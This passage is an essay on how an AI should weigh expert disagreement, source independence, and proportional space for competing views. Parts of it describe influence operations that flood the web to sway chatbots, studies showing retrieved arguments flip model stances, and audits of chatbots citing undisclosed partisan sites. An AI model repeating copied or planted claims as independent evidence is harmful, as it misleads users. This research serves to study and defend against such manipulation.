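Elga and Kelly agree that the number of people on each side means little unless those people formed their views independently. To see how much independence matters, suppose ten experts answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 70 percent of the time, and "yes" and "no" were equally likely beforehand. Seven say yes and three say no.

An expert is 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3, times as likely to say yes if the true answer is yes as if it is no. Each independent "yes" therefore multiplies the odds of yes by 7/3, and each independent "no" divides them by 7/3. The three "no" answers cancel three of the "yes" answers, which leaves odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, a probability of about 0.97.

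Now suppose that the seven all copied their answer from one source, so that together they count as one voice. One "yes" against three "no" answers gives odds of (3/7)², or about 0.18 to 1, and the probability of yes falls to about 0.16. The vote is still seven to three, but "no" is now much more likely to be right. Between these extremes, the result depends on how many separate sources the seven had:

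| Separate sources behind the seven "yes" answers | Probability of yes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.84 |
| 6 | 0.93 |
| 7 | 0.97 |

The table assumes that the three dissenters are independent of one another. If they shared one source and the seven shared another, the probability would be 0.5. An AI that checked for copying only among the majority would therefore give dissenters too much weight.

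Goldman puts the point more generally. Suppose that expert X believes a hypothesis H and then expert Y agrees. Y's agreement multiplies the odds of H by this ratio:

P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is true) / P(Y believes H, given that X believes H and H is false)

A blind follower of X agrees whether X is right or wrong, so the ratio is 1 and the odds stay the same. The ratio is also 1 for someone who adopts X's opinion only 80 percent of the time, or 40 percent, if that rate is the same whether the opinion is true or false. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. For example, Y might have run a separate experiment, or examined X's reasons and been ready to reject them.

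The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice could assume experts are independent unless there is evidence otherwise. Goldman disagrees, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same authorities. He adds that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how each group forms its beliefs should not side with the creationists, who rely more heavily on their opinion leaders.

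For example, if an AI had found the WHO's early statement that COVID-19 was not airborne and twenty articles repeating it, it would have had one opinion and twenty reports of that opinion.

### Lackey's challenge

Jennifer Lackey argues that an opinion can add evidence even when it depends on someone else's. Barnett illustrates her 2013 argument with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer, and Beth and Chad both give the opposite one, but Chad copied from Beth. According to Lackey, whether Chad's answer counts depends on how he copied. If he checked Beth's reasoning, or at least considered whether she was reliable, his agreement is some evidence that she was right. Lackey calls this *autonomous* dependence. If he would have copied anybody, he was irrational and so not Beth's peer. That is enough to explain why his answer is worthless, so no special rule about dependence is needed.

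Barnett accepts much of this but argues that we still need such a rule. If Chad copies everything Beth writes, he is as accurate as she is, so a definition of peers that requires only equal accuracy makes him her peer even though he adds nothing. Barnett also describes a case in which nobody copies and nobody is irrational. Dawn judges the sex of chickens by how they move their heads, while millions of other people judge it by how chickens strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, an onlooker should consider the two equally likely, because everyone who uses the strut method was bound to give the same answer.

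Barnett concludes that a second opinion depends completely on a first if someone who knew the first, and how both people form their views, could have predicted the second with certainty. Agreement adds evidence when the second person might have disagreed. Suppose that Beth is right 70 percent of the time, and that Chad checks her answers, never changing a correct one but catching half of her mistakes. If he agrees with her, the probability that she is right rises from 0.70 to 0.82. Agreement from an equally reliable independent expert would raise it to 0.84, so a careful check can add nearly as much as a separate opinion.

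*When experts disagree* (2006) also rejects Goldman's claim that non-independent opinions never add weight, and argues that his formal proof relies on an illegitimate assumption. Given the ratio above, both sides can accept that a follower who can tell good advice from bad adds evidence. The practical disagreement is over whether a particular follower can do this, which is difficult to find out.

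An AI should therefore ask whether the people who repeat a claim would have noticed if it were wrong. The WHO committee that reviewed 31 studies of vaccines and autism may not have collected new data, but its members could have found serious faults in the studies, so their agreement is some evidence. A website that copies the committee's press release adds no further evidence. The chicken example also shows why an AI shouldn't treat studies as independent just because different people wrote them. If ten minimum-wage studies all divide employment by current population, they may all miss the same job losses.

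### When a minority knows more

The calculations so far have assumed that every expert is equally reliable. Standpoint theory gives a reason to expect a minority to be more reliable than the majority on some subjects. It holds that what people are in a position to know depends partly on their history and social situation, so those who have resisted an oppression together may notice what others miss. In Fazelpour and Fleisher's example, a Black woman in the US who has the relevant standpoint may recognise that praise for a "Strong Black Woman" can express a harmful stereotype, when other people hear only a compliment.

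Weighing annotators by expertise can matter a great deal when they decide whether a post is hateful. Suppose two annotators with the relevant standpoint are right 90 percent of the time and eight others are right 60 percent of the time. All ten judge independently, and the two call a post hateful while the eight call it harmless. If the two labels were equally likely to begin with, the odds that the post is hateful are 9² to 1.5⁸, or about 3 to 1. A majority vote would label the post harmless, which is probably wrong.

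Belonging to a group does not by itself give someone a standpoint, so not everyone who shares the two annotators' demographic label should get the same weight. Fazelpour and Fleisher add that outsiders can acquire a standpoint by working with the group, and that recruiting by label can leave a developer wrongly confident of having included the relevant knowledge. They suggest working with community leaders, civil society organisations and advocacy groups instead. Participants are then more likely to have a relevant standpoint, but their views can also be less independent, since ten members of one advocacy group may have developed their opinions together.

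The 90 percent in the example is also hard to establish. If other annotators must take a group's word that it sees more than they do, any group can claim this. If they instead judge the group by how often it agrees with them, they will never discover that it was right and they were wrong. Goldman's kinds of evidence can help. For example, the minority may be able to explain a coded insult that the others missed, and people can then check how extremists use the phrase elsewhere. Fazelpour and Fleisher also note that feminist empiricism, a less demanding theory, supports many of the same conclusions based only on differences in people's evidence.

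In debates over assisted dying, people who have campaigned together for better disability care may know more than doctors do about how relatives or hospitals put pressure on patients. An AI should describe that experience when it reports their warning about such pressure. Writing only "disabled people oppose assisted dying" would leave out the experience behind the warning and suggest that all disabled people agree. Like psychiatrists, the campaigners are not authorities on every moral question that an assisted dying law raises.

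### Why frequency in training text is not expertise

A language model learns by predicting text, and claims that appear often in its training data tend to influence it more. But how often a claim appears depends on how many people discuss or copy it, as well as how many have investigated it. A claim that one person made up can appear thousands of times, while a careful study that refutes it appears only a few times. Unless developers correct for this, training can weight copies of one claim as if they were the judgments of independent experts.

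Propagandists have tried to take advantage of this. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), which covers research by the news-rating company NewsGuard, a Moscow-based network called Pravda published large numbers of false claims across the web to influence chatbots rather than human readers. But Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, tested chatbots on Kremlin-linked claims and concluded that references to such disinformation reflect a lack of reliable information on the subject, not successful manipulation.

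Later results suggest that flooding the web has a limited effect on chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), produced with NewsGuard, found that popular chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives from foreign states. The AI summaries above search results did so less often, but still in most cases. If Alyukov and colleagues are right, the danger is greatest on obscure subjects, where a few prolific publishers can supply most of what an AI finds.

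### How retrieved documents move a model's stance

Many AI systems search the web before they answer, so the documents they retrieve can change what they write. Triedman and Shmatikov (2025), in *MILLSTONE*, measured this effect on nine language models. They took 107 disputed questions, on subjects from gun control to whether golf is a sport, from ProCon, an Encyclopaedia Britannica website, along with 517 arguments for and 498 against. They worded each question neutrally in six ways, asked the model to choose between two positions, and repeated each test 15 times. The model received either no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models answered all the questions, at 105,930 prompts per model, and the other four answered the ten questions on which the first five disagreed most.

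Without arguments, the models often answered consistently. In 222 of 575 combinations of model and question, at least 95 percent of answers fell on one side. Arguments could still change their answers substantially. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to remove historic statues when given no arguments. It chose removal every time when given only arguments for it, and opposed removal 97.2 percent of the time when given only arguments against it.

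Triedman and Shmatikov summarise such changes in an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. It counts a change only if the model's most common answer flips, and it gives the most weight to flips when the arguments are balanced. On the ten most disputed questions, scores ranged from 5.67 for Grok 3 mini to 10.58 for Grok 3, which was 39.2 percent above the median. The scores look low partly because a model that changes sides only when all the arguments point one way earns few points. A high score can mean either that a model responds to reasons or that it is easy to manipulate.

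A single opposing argument moved the stance of eight of the nine models by more than 50 percent on at least one question each. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, a US health insurance law, it answered against the act every time. When it also read one argument in favour, it answered against the act only 6.7 percent of the time. If the arguments were four independent experts, each right 70 percent of the time, a three-to-one split would give the majority's view a 0.84 probability of being right. But one good argument can outweigh three bad ones, so the change isn't necessarily a mistake. The model may also have leaned towards the act before it read anything.

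Triedman and Shmatikov conclude that an authoritative source can easily sway a model. Their experiment shows that arguments can sway one, but they varied the number of arguments on each side, not the authority of the people who made them. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a model would give an epidemiologist more weight than a lobbyist. Adding names to the arguments might create a different problem, since a model could judge the same argument differently because of who wrote it. The models also had to pick a side, though in ordinary use they could report that people disagree. All nine models tested are much older than today's leading models, which may respond differently.

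Claude Opus 4 declined to take a side on gun control in 83.3 percent of the tests without arguments, but it stopped declining when it received arguments, even balanced ones. A developer who wants a model to stay neutral therefore has to test it both with and without search results. The same arguments also tended to persuade different models. The median correlation was 0.722 between models from the same family and 0.511 between models from different families, though Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost no correlation with the others. If a user consults three chatbots and they agree after reading the same web pages, their agreement may be little more informative than one chatbot's opinion.

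### Partisan sites in election answers

In September 2026, NewsGuard published an audit of the sources chatbots cite when people ask about US elections. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports the results, which NewsGuard's analysts described in Politico. The analysts gave seven chatbots prompts involving twelve partisan websites made to look like local newspapers, six left-leaning and six right-leaning. Of the 168 answers, 48.2 percent cited at least one of these sites, but only one answer told the reader that a site was partisan. In 7.7 percent of the answers, a partisan site was the only source the answer itself named.

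ChatGPT cited the sites most often, in 70.8 percent of its answers, and Grok least often, in 29.2 percent. The audit covered 168 answers from seven chatbots, so each chatbot's figure is based on only about 24 answers, and small differences between chatbots mean little. The prompts involved the twelve sites, so the overall figure doesn't measure how often chatbots cite partisan sites when voters ask ordinary questions. NewsGuard also has an interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT and Gemini. The audit did not measure whether voters believed the answers.

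NPR's reporting provides a partial check on the audit. Huo (2026) reports in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* that ChatGPT's answers drew on sites of unknown origin that were targeting important US House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. This supports NewsGuard's finding about ChatGPT but is more favorable to Google than the audit, in which Gemini cited partisan sites in 41.7 percent of its answers.

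Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3 percent of the answers in NewsGuard's audit and right-leaning ones in 11.9 percent. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often in the period, so the gap may not reflect political bias in the chatbots. If publishing volume explains the gap, a network can increase its share of an AI's answers by publishing more, without knowing more about the candidates.

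An AI could avoid much of this by finding out who owns a site before relying on it. The Alaska Independent belongs to American Independent Media. The Republican-aligned group One Nation is behind The Alaska Navigator. Readers could not learn this from the names alone, and the Juneau Independent, which reported who was behind both sites, has no connection with the Alaska Independent despite the similar name. When several sites in one network make the same claim about a candidate, the AI should count them as one source unless their reporters investigated it separately. It should also name the owner in the sentence that uses the claim, because readers may never open the link.

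## Dividing an answer between competing views

Once an AI has decided which views on a question deserve attention, it has to decide how much of the answer to give each one. Journalists traditionally give both sides about the same space, and on scientific questions this has often misled readers. According to *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) studied US newspaper coverage of climate change from 1988 to 2002 and found that half the articles gave sceptics as much attention as the scientific consensus.

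### Balanced and reliable reporting

The philosopher Mikkel Gerken (2020) traces the problem to a conflict between two principles of science reporting. Under *Balanced Reporting*, reporters should present opposing hypotheses without presenting any of them in a way likely to make the audience accept it. Under *Reliable Reporting*, they should report the hypotheses with the most reliable basis and avoid those without one. Each principle applies only "whenever feasible". A reporter writing about the claimed link between the MMR vaccine and autism has to break one of them, because Balanced Reporting requires equal treatment for people who believe in the link, while Reliable Reporting requires leaving their claim out.

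Gerken thinks critics who want to abandon balance in science reporting altogether go too far, because scientists rely on criticism from many points of view to find mistakes. He thinks each principle has a flaw. Balanced Reporting is too general. If the evidence strongly favours one side, equal treatment misleads readers who can't judge the evidence themselves, and makes a public controversy look like a scientific one. Reliable Reporting excludes too much. Reporters who followed it strictly would have to ignore new hypotheses, because these have no reliable basis until somebody tests them. They would also have to ignore the checks researchers often run for drug side effects they think unlikely, and problems that a minority community notices but lacks the resources to study.

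Gerken's repair starts from three features of scientific justification: it is usually more reliable than the alternatives, it comes in degrees, and scientists can normally put it into words. A reporter can therefore tell the audience what kind of support a hypothesis has and how strong that support is. The replacement principles, which again apply where feasible, build this in:

- *Inclusive Reliable Reporting*: report hypotheses in a way that favours the most reliably based ones, by indicating the nature and strength of the scientific justification for each.
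- *Epistemically Balanced Reporting*: report opposing hypotheses in a way that reflects the nature and strength of the scientific justification for each, or the lack of any.

Reporters may now mention a weak hypothesis and also show that it is weak, without the two conflicting. One of Gerken's examples is a web page on vaccine safety from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia. It first describes the basis for the claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study, which started the MMR scare, described 12 children with developmental delay, eight of whom had autism. The page then explains why the claim fails. Children receive the vaccine at about the age when autism first shows, so a proper test would compare autism rates in vaccinated and unvaccinated children, which Wakefield did not do.

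Gerken admits that reporters can't always do this. They may not understand the research well enough, they may lack space, and a surprising finding attracts more readers than an explanation of the evidence for it. An AI has less trouble with the first two problems, since it can read the studies and give more detail on request.

### Evidence or a count of experts

Other proposals for avoiding false balance would have reporters describe how expert opinion divides. Researchers usually call this "weight-of-evidence" reporting, but Dunwoody and Kohl renamed it "weight of experts" because in practice readers learn more about the experts than about the evidence. An AI following this approach would write that nearly all climate scientists accept that humans are warming the planet, while one following Gerken would explain, in simple terms, how greenhouse gases trap heat and what the temperature records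 show.

Gerken prefers to report the evidence, partly because readers may take a statement about consensus as a sign of the writer's politics. Gerken also thinks that people's belief in scientific results should rest on some appreciation of the reasons for them, which a headcount of experts doesn't provide. This matters for users' autonomy, since someone who knows only that 90 percent of experts agree can accept or reject the figure but can't examine the argument. Gerken cites experiments in which people responded well to explanations of the evidence, but acknowledges that they support the new principles only indirectly.

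A description of the evidence also shows when many experts rely on the same trial, which a count of experts does not. But many readers cannot tell how much weight a particular kind of study deserves. For them, the distribution of expert opinion is useful evidence of what the studies support, and Gerken accepts that information about consensus can accompany an account of the evidence. An AI can often give both in one sentence: "Almost all specialists think the drug works, because patients who took it in three randomised trials recovered sooner."

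Gerken's approach is harder to apply when experts disagree about how strong the evidence is. Some economists find job losses after minimum-wage increases, others find almost none, and each group disputes the other's methods. An AI therefore can't report how strong each side's case is without taking a position or saying whose assessment it is giving. It could write that Neumark and Rodriguez-Lopez consider the near-zero result an artefact of dividing by population, and then say whether it finds this convincing.

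Both new principles also leave open which views to mention. Under Epistemically Balanced Reporting, a story about tectonic plates can omit the theory that the Earth is flat, but a reporter who mentions the theory must make clear that it has no remaining scientific justification. Gerken suggests that a new hypothesis needs at least the potential to become reliably based, but leaves most decisions about inclusion to editors. An AI has no editor to decide which views each reply should include, so its developer needs some rule for this.

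### Three ways to measure diversity

Gerken's principles don't specify how many words a view should get, but work on diversity offers more exact measures. Steel, Fazelpour and colleagues (2018), in *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications*, distinguish three things people can mean when they call a group diverse. The "group" can be a committee or the airtime a broadcaster divides between positions, and the same reasoning applies to the words in an AI's answer. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga (2021), in *Diversity in Sociotechnical Machine Learning Systems*, apply these concepts to the design of AI systems.

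Under the *egalitarian* concept, diversity is greatest when every category has the same share. Researchers measure this with entropy and related formulas. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of an answer's words that go to each view, the standard formula for entropy in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Entropy is zero if one view gets every word, and it rises as the views' shares of the words become more equal. Blau's index, another common measure, is one minus the sum of the squared shares, which is the probability that two words picked at random belong to different views. Political scientists use the "effective number of parties", which is one divided by the sum of the squared shares. An answer that divides its words equally between three views has an effective number of three.

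Under the *representative* concept, a group is diverse if each type of member makes up the same share of the group as of some reference population. Diversity is then measured by how far the group is from that match. For an answer, this could be the number of words a writer would have to reassign between views so that each view's share of the words matched its share of experts.

The third concept, *normic* diversity, depends on how far a group departs from a category that people treat as the norm, often because that category holds power. Someone who thinks the assisted-dying debate has given too little say to the people a law would affect most might use this concept to justify giving them extra room. Standpoint theory supports the concept, but there are few measures of it. It can't govern a whole answer, because a group whose members all depart from the norm in the same way can count as fully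 diverse, so an answer containing only one minority's view would score very well. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga note that developers can instead combine the concepts, for example by giving some categories more weight in an egalitarian measure.

These concepts can rank the same two groups differently, and Fazelpour and De-Arteaga warn against choosing a measure out of habit. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on this work in their rule that AI output should give balanced space to equally justified views and proportional space where a consensus is justified. Developers can measure balance with entropy. Proportional space avoids amplifying outlier views without good reason.

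The rule matters little where experts split fairly evenly. In the poll on a $9 minimum wage, economists split 34 percent to 32 percent, with 24 percent uncertain. Even if "uncertain" counts as a view, a proportional answer of 300 words would give the three views about 113, 107 and 80 words. The entropy of that division is 1.57 bits, just below the maximum of 1.58 for three views. The rule is also unclear when one view is better supported than its rivals but not generally accepted. Many moral questions have no agreed measure of justification, so some researchers look instead for wording that opposing sides would approve of equally.

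If an AI gives each view space in proportion to its support, the split depends on whose opinions the AI counts. Steel and colleagues point out that coverage of climate change would look very different if it matched the opinions of the general public instead of those of climate scientists. *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping* reports that about 3 percent of climate scientists doubted the consensus in 2013, and quotes a US television presenter who said in 2014 that one in four Americans was sceptical. In a 300-word answer, the doubters would get nine words based on the share of scientists and 75 based on the share of Americans. For a question about how the climate works, it is better to count scientists, because evidence explains why so many of them agree. For a question about what voters want the government to do, it would make more sense to count voters.

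### Three hundred words for three views

Suppose a user asks whether a drug shortens an illness, and the AI has 300 words. Of the relevant specialists, 90 percent think the drug helps a lot, 8 percent think it helps slightly, and 2 percent think it does nothing. (The drug and the figures are invented.)

Dividing the answer equally gives each of the three views 100 words. This division has the highest possible entropy, 1.58 bits, but 170 of the 300 words would have to go to a different view to match the split among specialists. A reader who knew nothing else could easily conclude that the profession is evenly divided among the three views.

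Dividing a 300-word answer in proportion to support gives the views 270, 24 and 6 words. The entropy of this split is 0.54 bits, and the effective number of views is 1.2, compared with 3 under an equal split. Twenty-four words are enough for a claim and one reason: "About 8 percent think the drug helps only slightly, because the largest trial lost track of many patients who had stopped taking it early." Six words are enough for "Two percent think it does nothing", but not for a reason, so the reader learns that some people disagree but can't judge whether they have a point. The leading view gets 270 words, which may be more than it needs.

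Entropy does not depend on which view gets which share, so on its own it would miss a much worse mistake. If the AI gave 270 words to the view that the drug does nothing and six to the view that it helps a lot, the entropy would still be 0.54 bits. A developer who wants proportional answers therefore also has to measure how far the division of words is from expert opinion.

One way to fix the six-word problem is to have the AI leave out any view held by fewer than, say, 5 percent of specialists. Another is to have it give every view it mentions at least 40 words.

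| Rule | "Helps a lot" (90%) | "Helps slightly" (8%) | "Does nothing" (2%) | Entropy in bits | Words away from proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal room | 100 | 100 | 100 | 1.58 | 170 |
| Proportional room | 270 | 24 | 6 | 0.54 | 0 |
| Cut-off at 5 percent | 276 | 24 | 0 | 0.40 | 6 |
| Floor of 40 words | 220 | 40 | 40 | 1.10 | 50 |

The cut-off barely changes the numbers, but it removes a view completely. That is harmless if the 2 percent have no good argument. If they have noticed a real fault in the trials, the user will not hear of it until enough other specialists agree, and a new criticism usually starts with few supporters. A small counting error can also determine whether a view is included, since one held by 4.9 percent is dropped and one held by 5.1 percent stays.

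Wikipedia selects views by where they have been published, not by how many people hold them. Its policy asks for proportionate coverage of the "significant views that have been published by reliable sources". Larry Sanger, a co-founder, contrasts this with his own 2002 draft, which told editors to "fairly represent all sides of a dispute". The current policy keeps out a great deal of nonsense, but somebody has to decide which sources are reliable, and any view those sources ignore is left out.

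A floor of 40 words per view lets the AI give a reason for every view. But the 2 percent then get 13 percent of a 300-word answer, as much as a group four times their size. The number of views also needs a limit, since six minority views would take up 240 of the 300 words.

Both repairs, like equal room itself, depend on how the AI divides opinion into views. Suppose the 2 percent split into people who think the drug does nothing and people who think it works only as a placebo. Equal room would then give each of the four views 75 words, and the 2 percent would get half the answer. Fazelpour and De-Arteaga describe measures that weight categories by how similar they are, which would largely prevent this. An AI can also use similarity to write a clearer answer. Here, 98 percent of specialists agree that the drug helps, so the AI could open with that and present the main disagreement as being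 about how much it helps.

The AI could instead order the answer by the strength of the reasons, rather than allot words by the number of experts on each side. It might spend 140 words on the trials and what they found, 100 on the missing patients and how they could change the estimate, 30 on why a few specialists see no effect, and 30 on what a further trial could settle. The 8 percent then get far more than their proportional share because their objection affects how much benefit a patient should expect. The reader can still see from the order and wording which view is best supported.

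This approach comes closest to what Gerken recommends, but it also has drawbacks. The AI has to judge the reasons, and nothing in the procedure corrects it if it judges them badly. An outsider would need to know the subject to check the answer, whereas they could check a proportional answer by counting words. Readers may also still take the length of a passage as a sign of support, so the AI should include the rough split among specialists, which takes about ten words.

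### How false balance misleads

Besides giving views equal space, journalists can create false balance by pairing experts with non-experts, as *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping* describes. The Sun, a British tabloid, presented a debate about ending the coronavirus lockdown as one between "two experts", but one was a professor of international public health and the other an associate editor at an online magazine. Journalists can also set evidence against something irrelevant. During an interview about a government report on climate change, a US television presenter brought up the cold winter in the north-east, apparently as a challenge to the report. Counting the words given to each side would miss both problems. An irrelevant objection, for example, may be only one short sentence.

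In *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance*, Terzian explains how a balanced report can lead a reader to a false belief, and why the publisher is to blame. In the summer of 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire planned a debate on the question "Is climate change real?" Rupert Read, a Green Party campaigner, refused to appear opposite a climate change denier, but the BBC found another guest and went ahead. Terzian imagines a listener who hears two confident people disagree, accepts that the controversy is live, and concludes that the answer isn't known yet. The philosophers Aikin and Casey call this *bothsiderist* reasoning.

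Suspending judgement when experts disagree is often good reasoning. In Terzian's example, someone finds an unsigned painting and asks a university's only two experts whether it is by a famous artist. They disagree, so the owner should suspend judgement. Suppose a newspaper reports a similar disagreement but leaves out that one expert used a method most art historians consider unreliable. Its readers will also suspend judgement, and as far as they can tell, they are in the owner's position.

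Terzian argues that false balance gives its audience two pieces of misleading higher-order evidence. When the BBC invited a climate change denier to a debate, it suggested that the denier was credible and, because both guests seemed credible, that the evidence was divided. The other guest can show that the denier's evidence is bad, but this may not undo the effect because, as the philosopher Neil Levy points out, the invitation from a respected broadcaster still counts in the denier's favour. Most listeners know too little climate science to correct for this, so they can rationally draw a false conclusion.

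The broadcaster may have wanted only to show the audience how poor the denier's case was. Terzian uses the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation to explain why listeners still take the question to be open. People generally assume that a speaker says no more than is needed. When a serious broadcaster reports two claims that can't both be true, listeners look for a reason, and the obvious one is that both deserve consideration. Terzian adds that broadcasters can predict this inference and can choose another format. They are therefore reckless or negligent if they mislead their audience this way, even unintentionally.

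Much of this argument also applies to AI. Developers can study how people interpret thousands of answers, so they can foresee the inference at least as well as a broadcaster can. They also face a similar temptation, because a balanced answer protects them from accusations of bias without anyone having to check who is right.

Terzian thinks it would be absurd for the BBC to invite a guest and then expose the guest as incompetent. This objection applies less well to an AI, which can mention a weak view without inviting anyone to speak and can explain what is wrong with the view in the same sentence. What the user infers also depends on who brought the view up. If a parent asks only whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, and the AI volunteers a long account of the doubters, the parent may reasonably suspect that the doubters have a point. If the parent asks about the CDC's web page, an answer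 about that page doesn't imply this.

This suggests a way to fill the gap Gerken leaves. An AI should include a poorly supported view if the user has asked about it or is likely to run into it elsewhere, and should explain why. In an answer about vaccines, a phrase such as "you may have seen a US government page that says otherwise" would be enough. The AI would leave flat Earth theories out of an answer about tectonic plates, but would include them when answering somebody whose brother believes them.

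### False consensus

Grice's account also explains the opposite error, false consensus. People expect a speaker to say as much as is needed, so a user who reads a true account of only one view will tend to assume that it has no serious rival. *Post-Truth, False Balance and Virtuous Gatekeeping* briefly describes a related mistake, "false imbalance", in which journalists treat questions that involve values as though only experts could contribute to them. An answer on assisted dying that quoted only doctors would make this mistake. The same work notes that journalists can also mislead people by reducing six or seven well-supported positions to a debate between two. This combines false balance and false consensus, because it makes two positions look evenly matched and omits the rest.

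Several studies suggest that language models tend to leave out minority views. For part of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from people in the US on each of two questions and asked the participants whether they thought their own opinion was a minority one. Various models then summarised the opinions, and all of them represented the self-described minority less well than everyone else. A short summary that gave each view proportional room would also cover rare opinions less fully, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models present a false consensus.

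*Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cites a finding by Huang and colleagues that systems for summarising opinions can suppress minority views even when their summaries are similar in meaning, so a check on overall similarity could miss the loss. It also criticises earlier methods for having no explicit rule about how much minority views should influence a summary. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that groups of language models also overstate agreement when they re-enact a human discussion. False balance may be less of a problem than many people expect. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested how models respond to users who are sceptical about settled science and found that false balance was not the main way they failed.

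Whether false balance (giving both views equal room) or false consensus (leaving out the minority view) distorts more depends on how expert opinion divides. On a question with two views, a reader might assume that each view's share of the words equals its share of expert support. If the leading view has 90 percent support, equal room makes this reader underestimate that support by 40 percentage points, while leaving out the minority makes the reader overestimate it by 10. If the leading view has 55 percent, equal room produces an error of 5 points and leaving out the minority an error of 45. The two errors are equal when the leading view has 75 percent support, with false balance the larger error above that level and false consensus the larger below it.

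A small distortion can do a lot of harm. Going from 90 percent to 100 percent is a small step, but it removes any reason to prepare for being wrong, which can matter greatly if the mistake would be serious or permanent. The errors also differ in how easily a user can recover from them. Someone given a falsely balanced answer can at least see the better-supported view and ask which side has stronger evidence, while someone given a false consensus has no reason to ask. However, if Levy and Terzian are right, an impression that experts are divided can persist even after the user has heard good arguments against it.

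So neither error is always worse, but an AI can usually reduce the risk of both without making its answer much longer. In the drug example, it can give most of the answer to the trials, state the best objection in about 25 words, and say how many specialists share that objection and how strong it is. The objection takes only a few seconds to read, which is all the user loses if the majority is right, and it tells them what to ask about in case the minority is right.

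## Giving a verdict or leaving it to the user

An AI can describe every serious view on a question, in sensible proportion, without telling the user which is right. When someone asks whether moderate rises in the minimum wage reduce employment, the AI can stop after explaining why economists disagree, or it can add that small job losses seem more likely than none. Giving a verdict helps a user who has to act on the answer, and it makes the user's beliefs more accurate if the AI judges evidence well. But it also lets one company's product influence what very many people think about a disputed question. How serious this objection is depends on what epistemic autonomy requires, and people use that term in several senses.

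### What autonomy requires

Hardly anyone could live up to the most demanding ideal of autonomy, in which people work things out alone. An AI that respected this ideal would hand over the minimum-wage studies without saying which were right. A user who can't read a regression table would still depend on the AI's description of the studies, and everyone depends on other people for most of what they know. The ideal suits a student who has asked for practice, but not a shop owner who wants to know what to expect next year.

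In a second sense, people are autonomous when they believe things for reasons they understand. An AI system can respect this kind of autonomy and still give a verdict, as long as it includes the reasons. It could say "Job losses are probably small, because most published estimates are only slightly below zero", but not just "Job losses are probably small".

Autonomy can also mean choosing well whom to trust. A patient who picks a good surgeon and follows her advice has used their own judgement. By this standard, an AI system can give even a verdict without reasons, provided the user can tell how good the source is. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) applies this idea to technology, arguing that people can legitimately treat a system as an authority on a task if they understand well enough what it can and cannot do. Many users may lack that understanding. *How AI Models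 Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites research in which people in India often treated AI judgements as correct and safe whatever the stakes. It also cites an experiment in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who engaged with the reasoning.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, asks what a user should do with the verdict of an AI more reliable than they are. According to *preemptionism*, which Linda Zagzebski defends for human authorities, the verdict should replace the user's own reasons, since mixing in a less reliable person's judgement can only lower accuracy. Lange prefers a *total evidence* view, on which the user should weigh the verdict, often heavily, alongside their other reasons.

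The two views often recommend the same belief. Suppose an AI answers 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and a user answers 60 percent correctly, that "yes" and "no" are equally common, and that their mistakes are independent. When the two agree, they are right 93 percent of the time. When they disagree, the AI is right 86 percent of the time. The user should therefore accept the AI's answer either way, but with slightly less confidence when they disagree. A user who has kept their own reasons can also return to them if the AI turns out to be wrong.

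Lange lists four situations in which a user should withhold or reconsider deference to an AI: the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the AI, the AI shows bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or the user has evidence that the AI plausibly didn't consider. On contested questions, a comparably reliable authority usually disagrees. A user who followed Lange's rule would therefore seldom adopt an AI's verdict on the minimum wage outright, but they could follow the rule only if the AI told them that economists disagree, which a bare verdict doesn't do.

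### The case for epistemic paternalism

Some philosophers think it can be right to keep information from people so that they end up with better beliefs. Goldman named this practice *epistemic paternalism* in 1991. Judges, for example, keep hearsay and details of past crimes from jurors without consulting them. Jurors tend to give such evidence too much weight, and withholding it is meant to make the verdict more accurate. This conflicts with the seemingly obvious principle that someone who controls the evidence on a question should share everything relevant if doing so is easy. Goldman concluded that withholding evidence is sometimes justified, but only if there are grounds for thinking that the person who controls it is an expert.

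Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij extended the argument in a 2013 book. He defines this kind of paternalism as interfering with people's inquiry, without consulting them, in order to improve their beliefs. He argues that people need such interference because they are overconfident, accepting that biases are common but thinking themselves less affected, and so don't adopt the remedies voluntarily. He considers interference justified if the evidence indicates that it will leave everyone it affects with better beliefs, and if moral and other non-epistemic reasons don't count against it.

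The same reasoning could justify training an AI never to mention the CDC's revised page to parents who ask about vaccines. But Ahlstrom-Vij's condition is hard to meet here, because a judge's ruling affects twelve jurors who hear the same case, while the AI's silence would affect parents who differ greatly. Some would avoid a mistake, but those who had already seen the page would get no help with it.

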